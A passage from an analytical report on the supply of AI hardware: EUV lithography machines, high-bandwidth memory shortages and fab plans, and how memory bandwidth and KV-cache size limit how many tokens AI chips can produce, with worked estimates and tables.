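Whether shipments will level off is uncertain. In October, ASML said that even two increases of 30% wouldn't meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to expand further in 2028 and beyond. Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. But Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* forecasts that sales growth will slow to high single digits in 2029 and 2030, with little new capacity after the current expansion.

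The new machines also won't all be used to make AI processors. Lapedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an estimate from the investment bank TD Cowen that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 machines ASML ships in 2027, fewer than the 45 or so it needs. Much of the rest will go to memory makers, whose DRAM goes partly into AI chips, as HBM, and partly into phones and PCs.

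### How fast the machines run

Patel's calculation assumes a speed of 75 wafers an hour, which is its most doubtful input. ASML (2026) rates its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers an hour, and the previous model processed 160. Part of the gap probably arises because rated speeds assume a fixed dose of light for each exposure, and chipmakers often use a higher dose, which slows the machine. Machines also lose time between batches.

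Still, the assumed speed of the machines matters more than their exact number. Seven hundred machines could supply about 300 gigawatts of chips a year at half their rated speed, or 115 wafers an hour, and more than 600 gigawatts at the full 230. Patel's ceiling is therefore closer to a cautious estimate than to a physical maximum.

He also leaves out future improvements, for simplicity. According to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), a model rated at 260 wafers an hour will arrive in small numbers in 2027 and in larger numbers from 2028. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it expects to allow 330 wafers an hour in 2031. Going from 230 to 330 wafers an hour would be a 43% gain over five years, or about 7.5% a year.

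If the whole fleet improved at that rate, 16–17% more machines would give about 25% more passes. Old machines will slow the average improvement, but ASML can upgrade many of them without new cleanroom space. It expects revenue from services and upgrades to rise around 50% in 2026, mostly because customers want more output from machines they already own.

The table shows how speed and AI's share change the ceiling for a fleet of 700.

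| Average speed | All machines serve AI | Half serve AI |
|---|---|---|
| 75 wafers an hour | 200 GW a year | 100 GW a year |
| 112.5 wafers an hour (50% faster) | 300 GW a year | 150 GW a year |

If AI gets only half the machines, a 50% gain in speed therefore makes up for only part of the loss. The number of EUV passes needed per gigawatt could also rise. ASML says DRAM makers are replacing several exposures on older machines with single EUV exposures. Going from five to seven EUV passes per DRAM wafer would add 340,000 passes per gigawatt, or 17%, and cut the ceiling from 200 to about 171 gigawatts.

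Better chip designs would raise computing power further. But once making AI chips takes up every EUV machine, with total passes growing 1.25x a year, computing power per pass would have to double every year to keep AI compute sales growing 2.5x a year.

### High-NA machines and other light sources

ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for standard EUV machines. Their optics focus a wider cone of light, so they can print finer detail. ASML says customers have reported that one High-NA exposure can replace three standard ones on some layers. Suppose a future wafer needed 24 standard exposures, nine of them for three such layers. Using High-NA for those layers would cut the total to 18, so the same number of exposures could make a third more wafers.

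Intel is the furthest ahead in adopting High-NA EUV. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA for some layers of a PC processor, with yields that matched those of standard EUV machines. Intel can print these layers on either type of machine, so its High-NA machines already add some output. Samsung plans to start volume production with High-NA in 2028, beginning with DRAM, which could increase the supply of AI memory. TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA in volume until around 2030.

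The supply of High-NA machines is small too, at four in 2025, and they require the same kinds of specialists as standard machines. They also expose only half the usual area at a time, so the largest AI dies would need two exposures joined together. ASML, TSMC and other chipmakers are working on larger masks that would help, but they don't expect them until the first half of the 2030s. High-NA is therefore unlikely to raise the supply of AI processors much before 2030.

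Free-electron lasers, which make light by sending fast electrons past a row of magnets, could in principle produce more EUV light than the tin droplets used in standard machines. This could speed up each machine, but it wouldn't increase the number of machines, because each would still need Zeiss mirrors and precise stages. ASML's own 1,000-watt source won't reach its full effect until 2031, and outside developers would first have to show that their design can run reliably in a fab.

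A second maker of complete machines would change the supply more. Patel thinks that China may have some EUV capability by the end of the decade and that nobody else is close. Export controls stop Chinese chipmakers from buying ASML's EUV machines, so the first Chinese machines would probably go to them and do little to relieve the shortage at TSMC.

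## The supply of high-bandwidth memory

HBM has limited the output of AI chips since 2025. Memory makers will need more EUV machines later in the decade, but for now they lack cleanrooms to put them in. Patel expects no meaningful new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028.

### How HBM is made

An HBM stack starts as DRAM wafers. The maker etches thousands of narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with copper to form vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimeter, tests the dies and cuts them apart. It stacks eight, twelve or more dies, with tiny metal joints connecting their wires. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. The maker tests the finished stack before it goes to advanced packaging.

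The vertical wires let a stack send a lot of data at once. Patel says an HBM4 stack, the type used with Nvidia's Rubin chips, has 2,048 data connections along about 13 millimeters of the processor's edge. Each carries about 10 billion bits a second, so dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives

2,048 × 10 billion / 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes a second

DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in servers and PCs, would deliver only 64 to 128 gigabytes a second along the same edge, or 20 to 40 times less. The length of a processor's edge is limited, so designers can't easily make up the difference by adding more DDR5.

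### Wafer area per bit

A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). One reason is that the vertical wires and extra connections take up space that would otherwise hold memory cells. Another is that a single bad die or joint can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 dies has a 98% chance of working once stacked, only 0.98^12, or 78%, of stacks work. If an HBM die also held half as many bits per square millimeter as a DDR5 die, each usable bit would take 2 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6 times the area. Slightly lower yields would bring the ratio to three.

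The ratio is rising. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron now puts it above three and expects it to increase with each generation. An investor's notes on a 2025 Micron call, *Q2-25 FY24 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, record a forecast of more than four for HBM4E, the successor to HBM4. In October 2026, Samsung attributed the increase to HBM4E and HBM5 having larger dies and many more layers of metal wiring, as Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*. If the ratio rose from three to four, the same DRAM capacity would produce a quarter less HBM.

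### The effect on phones and PCs

Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. If HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the capacity used for one B300's memory could instead make 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. If it takes four times as much, the same capacity would be enough for 96 phones.

Patel expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, with sales of cheaper phones falling most. Half a billion fewer phones, at 6 gigabytes each, would free 3 billion gigabytes of DRAM. The manufacturing capacity for that DRAM could instead make 1 billion gigabytes of HBM, enough for 3.5 million B300s or 8.7 million H100-equivalents, about 60% of the AI compute installed in 2025. Memory makers would also need enough equipment to stack and test the HBM.

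Higher prices push phone and PC makers out of the market. Patel estimates that the cost of the 12 gigabytes of DRAM in an iPhone tripled from about $50 to $150. Makers of cheap phones are hurt more because memory is a larger part of their phones' cost and their margins are thinner. By June 2026, Micron also expected unit sales of phones and PCs to fall, but it thought revenue would grow because people would keep buying expensive models. Samsung makes both memory and phones. Mathur (2026), in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*, reports that its mobile and networks business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, while its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won.

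AI data centers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM, so HBM is only part of their demand for memory. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* (2026) says data centers will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Patel, speaking early that year, said consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand. The two figures can't both measure the same quantity. The 70% may be a share of revenue, since data centers buy more expensive memory.

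### HBM's cost and rising memory prices

Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. By late 2025, Nvidia and the three other large US chip designers could take nearly all of the supply, partly because US export controls had closed the Chinese market. China had been a major buyer before that, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone. Prices and unfilled orders are better evidence of a shortage than the four companies' share, which could be high without one because HBM has few uses outside AI.

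HBM rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Total component spending by the four companies grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. If only the memory costs are uncertain, the two shares could be 48–56% and 60–67%. The ranges would overlap if every component's cost were off in the least favorable direction, but that is unlikely. Much of the increase comes from chips carrying more memory. The B300, for example, has 3.6 times as much as the H100.

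Prices rose fastest in 2026. Micron's average DRAM price rose about 20% in the quarter ending in November 2025. It rose a little over 60% in the quarter ending in May 2026, according to Moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call* (2026). Between those two quarters, Micron's gross margin rose from 57% to 85%. The price averages cover all of Micron's DRAM, so they also reflect changes in what it sells.

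HBM prices responded later because makers and customers agree on them about a year ahead. Sebastien Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, explains that makers moved toward HBM because it earned more profit per wafer. By 2026, ordinary DRAM had higher margins, which weakened the incentive to convert more wafers to HBM. UDN's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺 客戶長約卡位、銅鑼廠明年出貨* (2026) reports that Micron has sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices than in 2026, which will narrow the gap in margins and should partly restore that incentive.

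### Sold-out years

The three main makers of high-bandwidth memory all said in their latest results that they had sold most or all of their 2027 supply, but they gave different forecasts for the shortage.

| Company | Sold in advance | Expected length of shortage |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | DRAM and HBM through 2029, including orders under negotiation | Through 2030 |
| Samsung | All HBM for 2027 | Through at least 2028 |
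| Micron | Most HBM for 2027 | No end in sight; 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026 |

Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026) quotes SK hynix as calling its output "effectively sold out", but the company has signed long-term contracts for only a little over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The rest depends on negotiations that the company expects to succeed.

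SK hynix also says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so true demand may be lower. But *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年* (Dong, 2026) reports that some customers are considering stacks of eight dies instead of twelve so that they can build more AI systems from the same supply, which suggests that much of the demand is real.

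Memory makers benefit when investors expect a long shortage. Samsung's shares fell by as much as 6.2% on the day it forecast a shorter shortage than SK hynix did, although investors were also disappointed about shareholder payouts, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Companies have also begun to forecast longer shortages. In April 2026, Samsung expected significant shortages through at least 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027* (2026).

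### Why supply responded late

Memory has long been a boom-and-bust business. According to Fortune (2026), high prices usually lead makers to build too much, prices collapse, and makers cut back until the next shortage. The last bust came just before AI demand took off. Makers lost money in 2023, and Patel says they built no new fabs for three to four years.

In 2024, AI companies began developing reasoning models, which work through long texts and need more memory to store them. Patel says this demand took about a year to raise memory prices, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building fabs. Each fab then takes about two years to build.

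Construction is also getting slower. Micron blames permits, limited energy infrastructure and a shortage of skilled workers. Each new generation of DRAM adds fewer bits per wafer than the last, so growth depends more on new cleanrooms. Samsung therefore expects the industry's higher investment in 2027 to add little output in 2028. Micron's chief executive says in Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) that most of the company's extra spending is for construction, mainly to provide cleanrooms from late 2028.

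Makers still worry about building too much. Kwon and Park (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that SK hynix is bringing forward construction of its new fab buildings but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines in line with demand.

### New memory fabs

Of the main projects that SK hynix and Micron have announced, only M15X was producing memory in October 2026.

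| Site | Status or planned date |
|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | In production; full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first phase, South Korea | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| SK hynix M17, Cheongju | Cleanrooms to open in stages |
| Micron Tongluo, Taiwan | Significant shipments from mid-2027 |
| Micron Idaho, first fab | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron Idaho, second fab | First wafers in late 2028 |
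| Micron New York, first fab | Supply from 2030 |

Micron bought the Tongluo fab, which saves time because the building already exists, and is adding a second cleanroom of similar size there. It is also building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore that should start production in early 2027. Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won ($57.5 billion) in its chip division in 2026, 62% more than in 2025, but this figure includes its foundry business.

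SK hynix and Micron gave dates for these projects but did not say how many wafers they would make. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, which implies world output of around 2.25 million a month. Raising that by 10% would take another 225,000 wafers a month, or two to three fabs making 100,000 each. As at TSMC, fabs that open in 2027 will add to supply mostly in 2028.

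Makers are adding some capacity faster by moving cleanroom space from NAND, the memory used for storage, to DRAM, and by upgrading existing lines to newer processes. But taking space from NAND limits the supply of storage, which AI data centers also need.

### Customer prepayments

Large customers now pay in advance to secure memory. By June 2026, Micron had signed contracts that would bring in $22 billion in deposits and other financial commitments, including about $18 billion in cash. The $22 billion had grown to $32 billion by the end of September. The customers must pay for fixed volumes, usually for five years, and Micron will return the deposits toward the end of the contracts. SK hynix also includes deposits in its long-term contracts. Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

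A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion according to CSIS, so $32 billion would pay for about two. Micron can already afford that, since its operations generated $44 billion in cash in the latest quarter alone, and its capital spending for the whole fiscal year was $27 billion. The contracts help more by reducing the risk that customers will disappear before a fab opens. They may persuade makers to start projects sooner, but they can't do much to shorten construction.

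### Chinese memory makers

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could add to the supply from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which together make more than 90% of the world's DRAM. Without ASML's EUV machines, CXMT will find it harder to produce the densest DRAM. Any HBM it makes will probably go first to Chinese AI chip designers, because export controls restrict their access to foreign HBM.

Chinese makers could still affect the global supply of HBM indirectly. Suppose they supply 8% of the world's DRAM, double their output and sell the extra memory to phone and PC makers. Other companies could then move a similar amount of capacity to HBM without reducing the supply for phones and PCs. If HBM used 15% of the world's DRAM wafers beforehand, its share could rise to around 23%, an increase of about half. But Korea JoongAng Daily cites local reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are seeking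 long-term supplies of server memory from Samsung and SK hynix. This suggests Chinese makers can't yet meet demand even in China.

### Growth in HBM bits and bandwidth

The supply of HBM bits equals total DRAM bits multiplied by HBM's share of them. In June 2026, Micron expected industry DRAM shipments to grow by a low-to-mid 20s percent that year. SK hynix expects growth in the mid-20s percent in 2027. New fabs will increase supply in 2028, but more complex products will offset some of the gain, so 1.2x to 1.25x a year is a reasonable range for growth in total DRAM bits over the whole period.

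HBM's share of bits depends on its share of wafers, h, and the number of ordinary bits given up for each HBM bit, r:

share of bits = (h / r) / (1 − h + h / r)

The table assumes that HBM used 15% of DRAM wafers in 2025 and shows a slow and a fast case for 2028.

| | 2025 | 2028, slow | 2028, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Ordinary bits given up per HBM bit | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
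| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 5.6% | 9.7% | 16% |
| Annual growth of all DRAM bits | | 1.2x | 1.25x |
| Annual growth of HBM bits | | 1.4x | 1.8x |

If HBM already used 20% of wafers in 2025, the growth rates would fall to 1.3x and 1.6x. The full range is therefore about 1.3x to 1.8x a year. In December 2025, Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow from $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, or 1.4x a year. That forecast is in dollars, and HBM prices have risen since, so revenue will probably grow faster than Micron expected.

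Bandwidth should grow faster than bits because newer stacks move data more quickly. Naji gives a bandwidth of 1.2–1.3 terabytes a second for an HBM3E stack and more than 2 for HBM4, while Patel gives 2.5 for HBM4. For stacks of equal capacity, moving from HBM3E to HBM4 raises bandwidth per bit by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Shorter stacks could raise it a little more, because each would hold fewer bits but have the same number of connections. If this raises the upper factor to 2.25 and the move to HBM4 takes three years, bandwidth per bit grows 1.17x to 1.31x a year. Total HBM bandwidth shipped would then grow about 1.5x to 2.4x a year. The lower half of that range looks more likely, since Dong cites reports that Nvidia has relaxed its speed requirements for HBM4 to ease the shortage.

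These rates are below the recent 2.5x annual growth in AI compute sales. To maintain that pace, designers would have to cut the amount of HBM per unit of computing power by 28–48% a year. That amount has recently risen, from 80 gigabytes in an H100 to about 115 gigabytes per H100-equivalent in a B300. US companies also can't repeat the gain they made by taking over China's share of HBM.

### When the shortage could end

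If demand is D times supply, and supply and demand grow by factors of S and G each year, the gap closes after ln D / ln(S / G) years. SK hynix expects the AI data center market to grow about 40% a year to 2030. The table uses that rate as a rough guide to growth in HBM demand, starting in late 2026.

| Annual growth of HBM supply | If demand is twice supply | If demand is 1.3 times supply |
|---|---|---|
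| 1.3x | Never | Never |
| 1.5x | 10 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.6x | 5.2 years | 2 years |
| 1.8x | 2.8 years | 1 year |

The shortage could end in 2027 only if customers have greatly exaggerated their needs and supply grows at the top of the estimated range. It could end in late 2028 if demand is only 1.3 times supply and supply grows 1.6x a year. SK hynix's forecast of a shortage through 2030 is also plausible. Closing a twofold gap by the end of 2030 would require supply to grow about 1.65x a year, so the new fabs would have to sustain rapid growth after 2028.

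The shortage may worsen before it eases. SK hynix expects large cloud companies to increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, faster than the supply of HBM, measured in bits, is likely to grow. Long-term contracts could also prolong the shortage, because many cap prices and so give customers less reason to cut back. Micron's largest contracts, for example, cap the prices of existing products at their level in the second quarter of 2026. A sharp fall in AI spending would end the shortage sooner, but memory makers could then face a glut just as their new fabs open.

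## How memory limits the number of tokens a chip produces

HBM limits both how many AI chips the industry can build and how many tokens each chip can produce. A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the model and a record of the earlier text from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In the formula for research labor, memory therefore affects e, the work done per unit of compute, as well as C.

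### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. For each token, it computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers that let the model find and use earlier text when processing later tokens, and stores them in the KV cache. In the second phase, decode, it writes the answer. For each new token, the processor reads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the KV cache, does the arithmetic and adds an entry to the cache. It must finish each token before starting the next.

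During prefill, the processor fetches each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens, but during decode it uses each weight for only one token per sequence of text. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that the model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes from memory per arithmetic operation in decode as in prefill.

Operators reduce the memory reads per token by batching, or running many sequences together. One pass through the weights then produces one token for every sequence in the batch. But each sequence has its own earlier text, so the processor must still read a separate KV cache for each one.

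Chip design has made the imbalance worse. The 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80x between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17x (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). *MLSYSIM* (2026) simulated a small model writing a single sequence and found that 10% more bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, while 10% faster arithmetic made no difference.

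### The output of one chip

Let W be the size of the weights, B the number of sequences in the batch and k the size of the KV cache for each sequence. If reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic, then

step time = (W + B × k) / bandwidth

tokens per second = B / step time

A chip with eight HBM4 stacks has about 288 GB of memory and 20 terabytes a second of bandwidth. If a model's weights take up 100 GB and each sequence needs 2 GB of KV cache, the remaining 188 GB holds 94 sequences. Each step generates one token for every sequence and reads the full 288 GB, which takes 14.4 milliseconds, so the chip produces about 6,500 tokens a second.

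| Cache per sequence | Sequences | Step time | Tokens per second, whole chip | Tokens per second, each sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 10 | 6 ms | 1,670 | 167 |
| 2 GB | 94 (full) | 14.4 ms | 6,500 | 69 |
| 1 GB | 188 (full) | 14.4 ms | 13,100 | 69 |
| 8 GB | 23 (full) | 14.2 ms | 1,620 | 70 |

Going from 10 sequences to 94 almost quadruples the chip's output, but each sequence runs at less than half the speed. Halving the cache per sequence would double the output of a chip whose memory is full, without slowing any sequence. Doubling the memory bandwidth would also double the output, but doubling the memory capacity would raise it by only 27%, to about 8,300 tokens a second, because the chip would have to read twice as much memory at each step.

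The arithmetic for this batch takes much less time than reading memory. If the weights are 100 billion one-byte numbers, each weight needs two operations per token, and the chip does 5,000 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic for 94 tokens takes 3.8 milliseconds, about a quarter as long as the reading. This ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones.

Real chips produce far fewer tokens than the formula predicts. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7–8 billion parameters writing one sequence at a time. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate 30% for larger batches on newer chips in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Their estimate accounts for time lost to communication between chips. At 30%, the full example chip would produce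 about 2,000 tokens a second instead of 6,500. The comparisons in the table would still hold if every case lost the same share.

### Long research tasks

The KV cache usually grows in proportion to the length of the text. An AI that answers a short question needs only a small cache, but one that spends hours on a research problem accumulates papers, code, error messages and its own reasoning, and it needs access to all of them. If its text becomes four times as long, the cache per sequence grows from 2 GB to 8 GB and the chip's output falls by three quarters.

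In reasoning models, the cache grows mainly from the model's own output rather than the prompt, according to *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of compression methods.

An agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps, generates no tokens while it waits for a program or an experiment to finish, but its cache still takes up memory. The operator can leave the cache in HBM, which uses capacity; move it to cheaper memory, which uses bandwidth; or delete it and repeat the prefill later, which uses arithmetic.

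### Slower agents on cheaper memory

A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds at least three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. In an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI chips could use ordinary DRAM instead. An agent that works alone for hours doesn't need to reply quickly, so it might tolerate slower memory, and the same number of wafers would hold far more text.

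Patel of SemiAnalysis replied that bandwidth per wafer matters more than bits per wafer. Since DDR5 has only a twentieth to a fortieth of HBM4's bandwidth along the same length of chip edge, the arithmetic units would be idle while data loads. DDR5's extra capacity wouldn't help much, because a larger batch has more KV cache to read at every step.

Ma and Patterson give approximate figures that allow a rough test of this reply. They assume a slower version of HBM4 than Patel does. LPDDR5 is the low-power DRAM used in phones.

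| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 41 GB/s |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 4 GB/s |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 17 GB/s |

HBM produces more tokens per DRAM wafer than ordinary DRAM does. The wafer capacity used for the example chip's 288 GB of HBM could make about 864 GB of ordinary DRAM. As DDR5 modules, that memory would have a total bandwidth of 0.7 terabytes a second, and the formula gives about 300 tokens a second. As LPDDR5 modules, it would have a bandwidth of 2.8 terabytes a second and produce about 1,200 tokens a second, less than a fifth of the output with HBM. Each sequence would get about 3 tokens a second, so three hours of writing would take almost three days.

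Patel also argued that customers don't want slow agents. He estimated that Anthropic could cut the price of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of four to five by running it at half the speed on the same HBM chips, but the company doesn't offer that option. The formula gives a similar trade-off. A full batch on the example chip produces 3.9 times as many tokens per second as a batch of 10, but each sequence runs 2.4 times slower.

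This part of his reply is weaker for research labor. Paying customers may value speed, but an AI company could run many slow agents on its own research and get more work from each chip, although projects whose steps depend on each other would take longer. Large batches on HBM already provide most of this gain in work per chip.

The price gap between the two kinds of memory had been widening before the shortage. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 1.35x from 2023 to 2025, while that of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but they expect the gap to keep widening in the long run. The gap makes ordinary DRAM attractive as a second layer of memory behind HBM, for uses where bandwidth matters less.

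### Smaller caches

*HySparse2* (2026) divides methods for shrinking the KV cache into four types. A model can share keys and values between attention heads (the parts of a layer that look up earlier text), merge several tokens into one entry, share entries between layers, or store each number with fewer bits. Designers can combine these methods, and the savings multiply.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has shrunk the cache more than any other developer that publishes its designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that merge groups of tokens. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 10% as much cache as the company's previous model, V3.2, and about 2% as much as a common design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds sharing between layers and stores the main cache with four bits per number instead of eight, which alone nearly halves it. The part of the cache that grows with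 the text now takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. A million tokens therefore need 0.89 GB, less than half of what the example chip sets aside for one sequence.

The cache sizes are easy to check because DeepSeek publishes its models. The smaller cache's effect on quality is less clear because V4.1-Flash scores better than V4-Flash but also has almost twice as many parameters.

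Other methods work on existing models. *SGD-KV* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests which attention heads are best at summarizing long texts and gives those heads more of the cache. It cut cache memory by up to 75% in two Qwen models, with texts of up to a million tokens. *AnchorKV* (2026) compresses the cache without dropping any tokens. At 20x compression, it scored higher on three long-text benchmarks than methods that delete entries did at 10x.

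Some methods reduce how much the processor reads but not how much the chip stores. Quest, an earlier method covered in the survey, keeps the full cache in memory and loads only the parts that look most relevant to the next token. If the example chip read a quarter of each cache but stored all of it, its output would roughly double, to 12,800 tokens a second. If it also stored only a quarter, it could hold 376 sequences and its output would instead quadruple.

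All methods that skip or delete text rely on guesses about what will matter later. According to the survey, text that has received little attention so far may become critical. That risk is probably higher in research, where one line in an early log can explain a result that appears many hours later. Benchmarks may not capture this risk.

### Sparse experts, offloading and drafts

Most large models now use sparse experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token.

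The reduction in memory reads depends on the batch size. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and each token uses eight at random. A batch of 10 would use about 27% of the experts, but a batch of 94 would use about 95%, so the processor would have to read nearly all the weights. The chip also has to store every expert. At half a byte each, the 552 billion main parameters of V4.1-Flash take 276 GB, which would nearly fill the example chip's memory. Operators therefore spread such models over many chips and use the same weights to process a much larger batch.

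Sparse experts and small caches work well together. If the cache in the example shrank to a tenth of its size, the chip could hold 940 sequences and the memory formula would give 65,000 tokens a second, but arithmetic would limit output to 25,000. Sparse experts raise the arithmetic limit by using fewer weights per token.

Offloading moves part of the cache to the host computer's ordinary memory. This saves HBM, but the link between the GPU and the host is slow. *Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) keeps a compressed cache, 6.25% of the full size, on the GPU and fetches more from the host only when the compressed version isn't accurate enough. It produced 1.6 times as many tokens a second as a system that kept the whole cache in host memory and fetched all of it at each step. Because that baseline is slow, the result doesn't show that offloading can match the speed of keeping the whole cache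 in HBM.

Offloading works better for agents that are waiting for a tool, because the operator moves their caches only when they stop and restart. DeepSeek keeps such caches in host memory or on solid-state drives. High-bandwidth flash, a proposed product that stacks storage chips as HBM stacks DRAM, could hold the weights. Ma and Patterson expect a stack to store 512 GB and match the read speed of their HBM4 stack. Moving the example chip's weights to flash would free enough HBM for 50 more sequences. But flash wears out with frequent writes, so it can't hold a cache that changes with every token.

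Speculative decoding produces more tokens each time the chip reads the large model's weights from memory. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. Emberson and Sevilla put the gain at about 3x for decode with a fixed batch, and 1.6x to 2x when they include prefill, which speculative decoding doesn't speed up.

These methods raise e without new chips. But developers also use the saved memory to offer longer contexts, so tokens per chip grow less than the cache shrinks.

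### Growth in total bandwidth

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total has grown 4.1x a year. Epoch treats the total as a rough measure of the world's capacity to run AI models.

Epoch AI estimated total bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips shipped each quarter by the bandwidth of each type. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI modeled the switch from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve and gave more weight to versions of the curve that matched six public clues, such as reports of when mass production began. Different assumptions about chip variants give a total of 68 to 75 million and growth of 4.0x to 4.5x a year. The series leaves out smaller makers and counts chips that owners haven't yet installed.

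Total HBM bandwidth is unlikely to keep growing 4.1x a year. At that rate, the latest year's shipments make up 76% of the total. If annual shipments now grow 1.5x to 2.4x, as the outlook for memory production suggests, the total will grow only 2.1x to 2.8x in the following year, and its growth rate will then approach that of shipments.

### World token supply and demand

Emberson and Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's AI chips could produce. They assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million GPUs, ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute.

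The time needed for arithmetic and for memory reads can be calculated separately for each phase. Prefill needs mostly arithmetic and decode needs mostly bandwidth, so an operator can overlap them by processing new prompts while other sequences wait for memory. The total time is then the longer of the total arithmetic time and the total reading time. By this calculation, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, memory limits a rack of 72 GPUs until it serves about 870 simultaneous users, when arithmetic becomes the limit.

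They then adjusted the model to match 111 real test runs, which gave efficiencies of 65% for arithmetic and 30% for bandwidth. They required at least 35 tokens a second for each user.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Five hundred million tokens a second would be enough to run about 14 million agents at once if each wrote 35 tokens a second. This figure counts running copies, not the number of human researchers whose work they could match.

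Emberson and Sevilla expect the supply of tokens from a fixed model to grow 3.4x a year, in line with arithmetic capacity, which has grown more slowly than memory bandwidth. They estimate demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as staff at Meta or Apple. They estimate that demand is growing about 10x a year, based on the tokens processed by Google and by all providers together. If demand outgrows supply, they expect tokens from large models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller models.

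Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says such articles are informal and give their authors' own views. The supply figure assumes every chip in the calculation runs inference, although companies use many for training. It also treats each request as new, so the model has to process all 128,000 input tokens to write 1,000. A real agent can reuse the cache from its previous step, which avoids most of that arithmetic. The figure for long tasks is therefore probably too low, and memory probably limits them more than the calculation implies.

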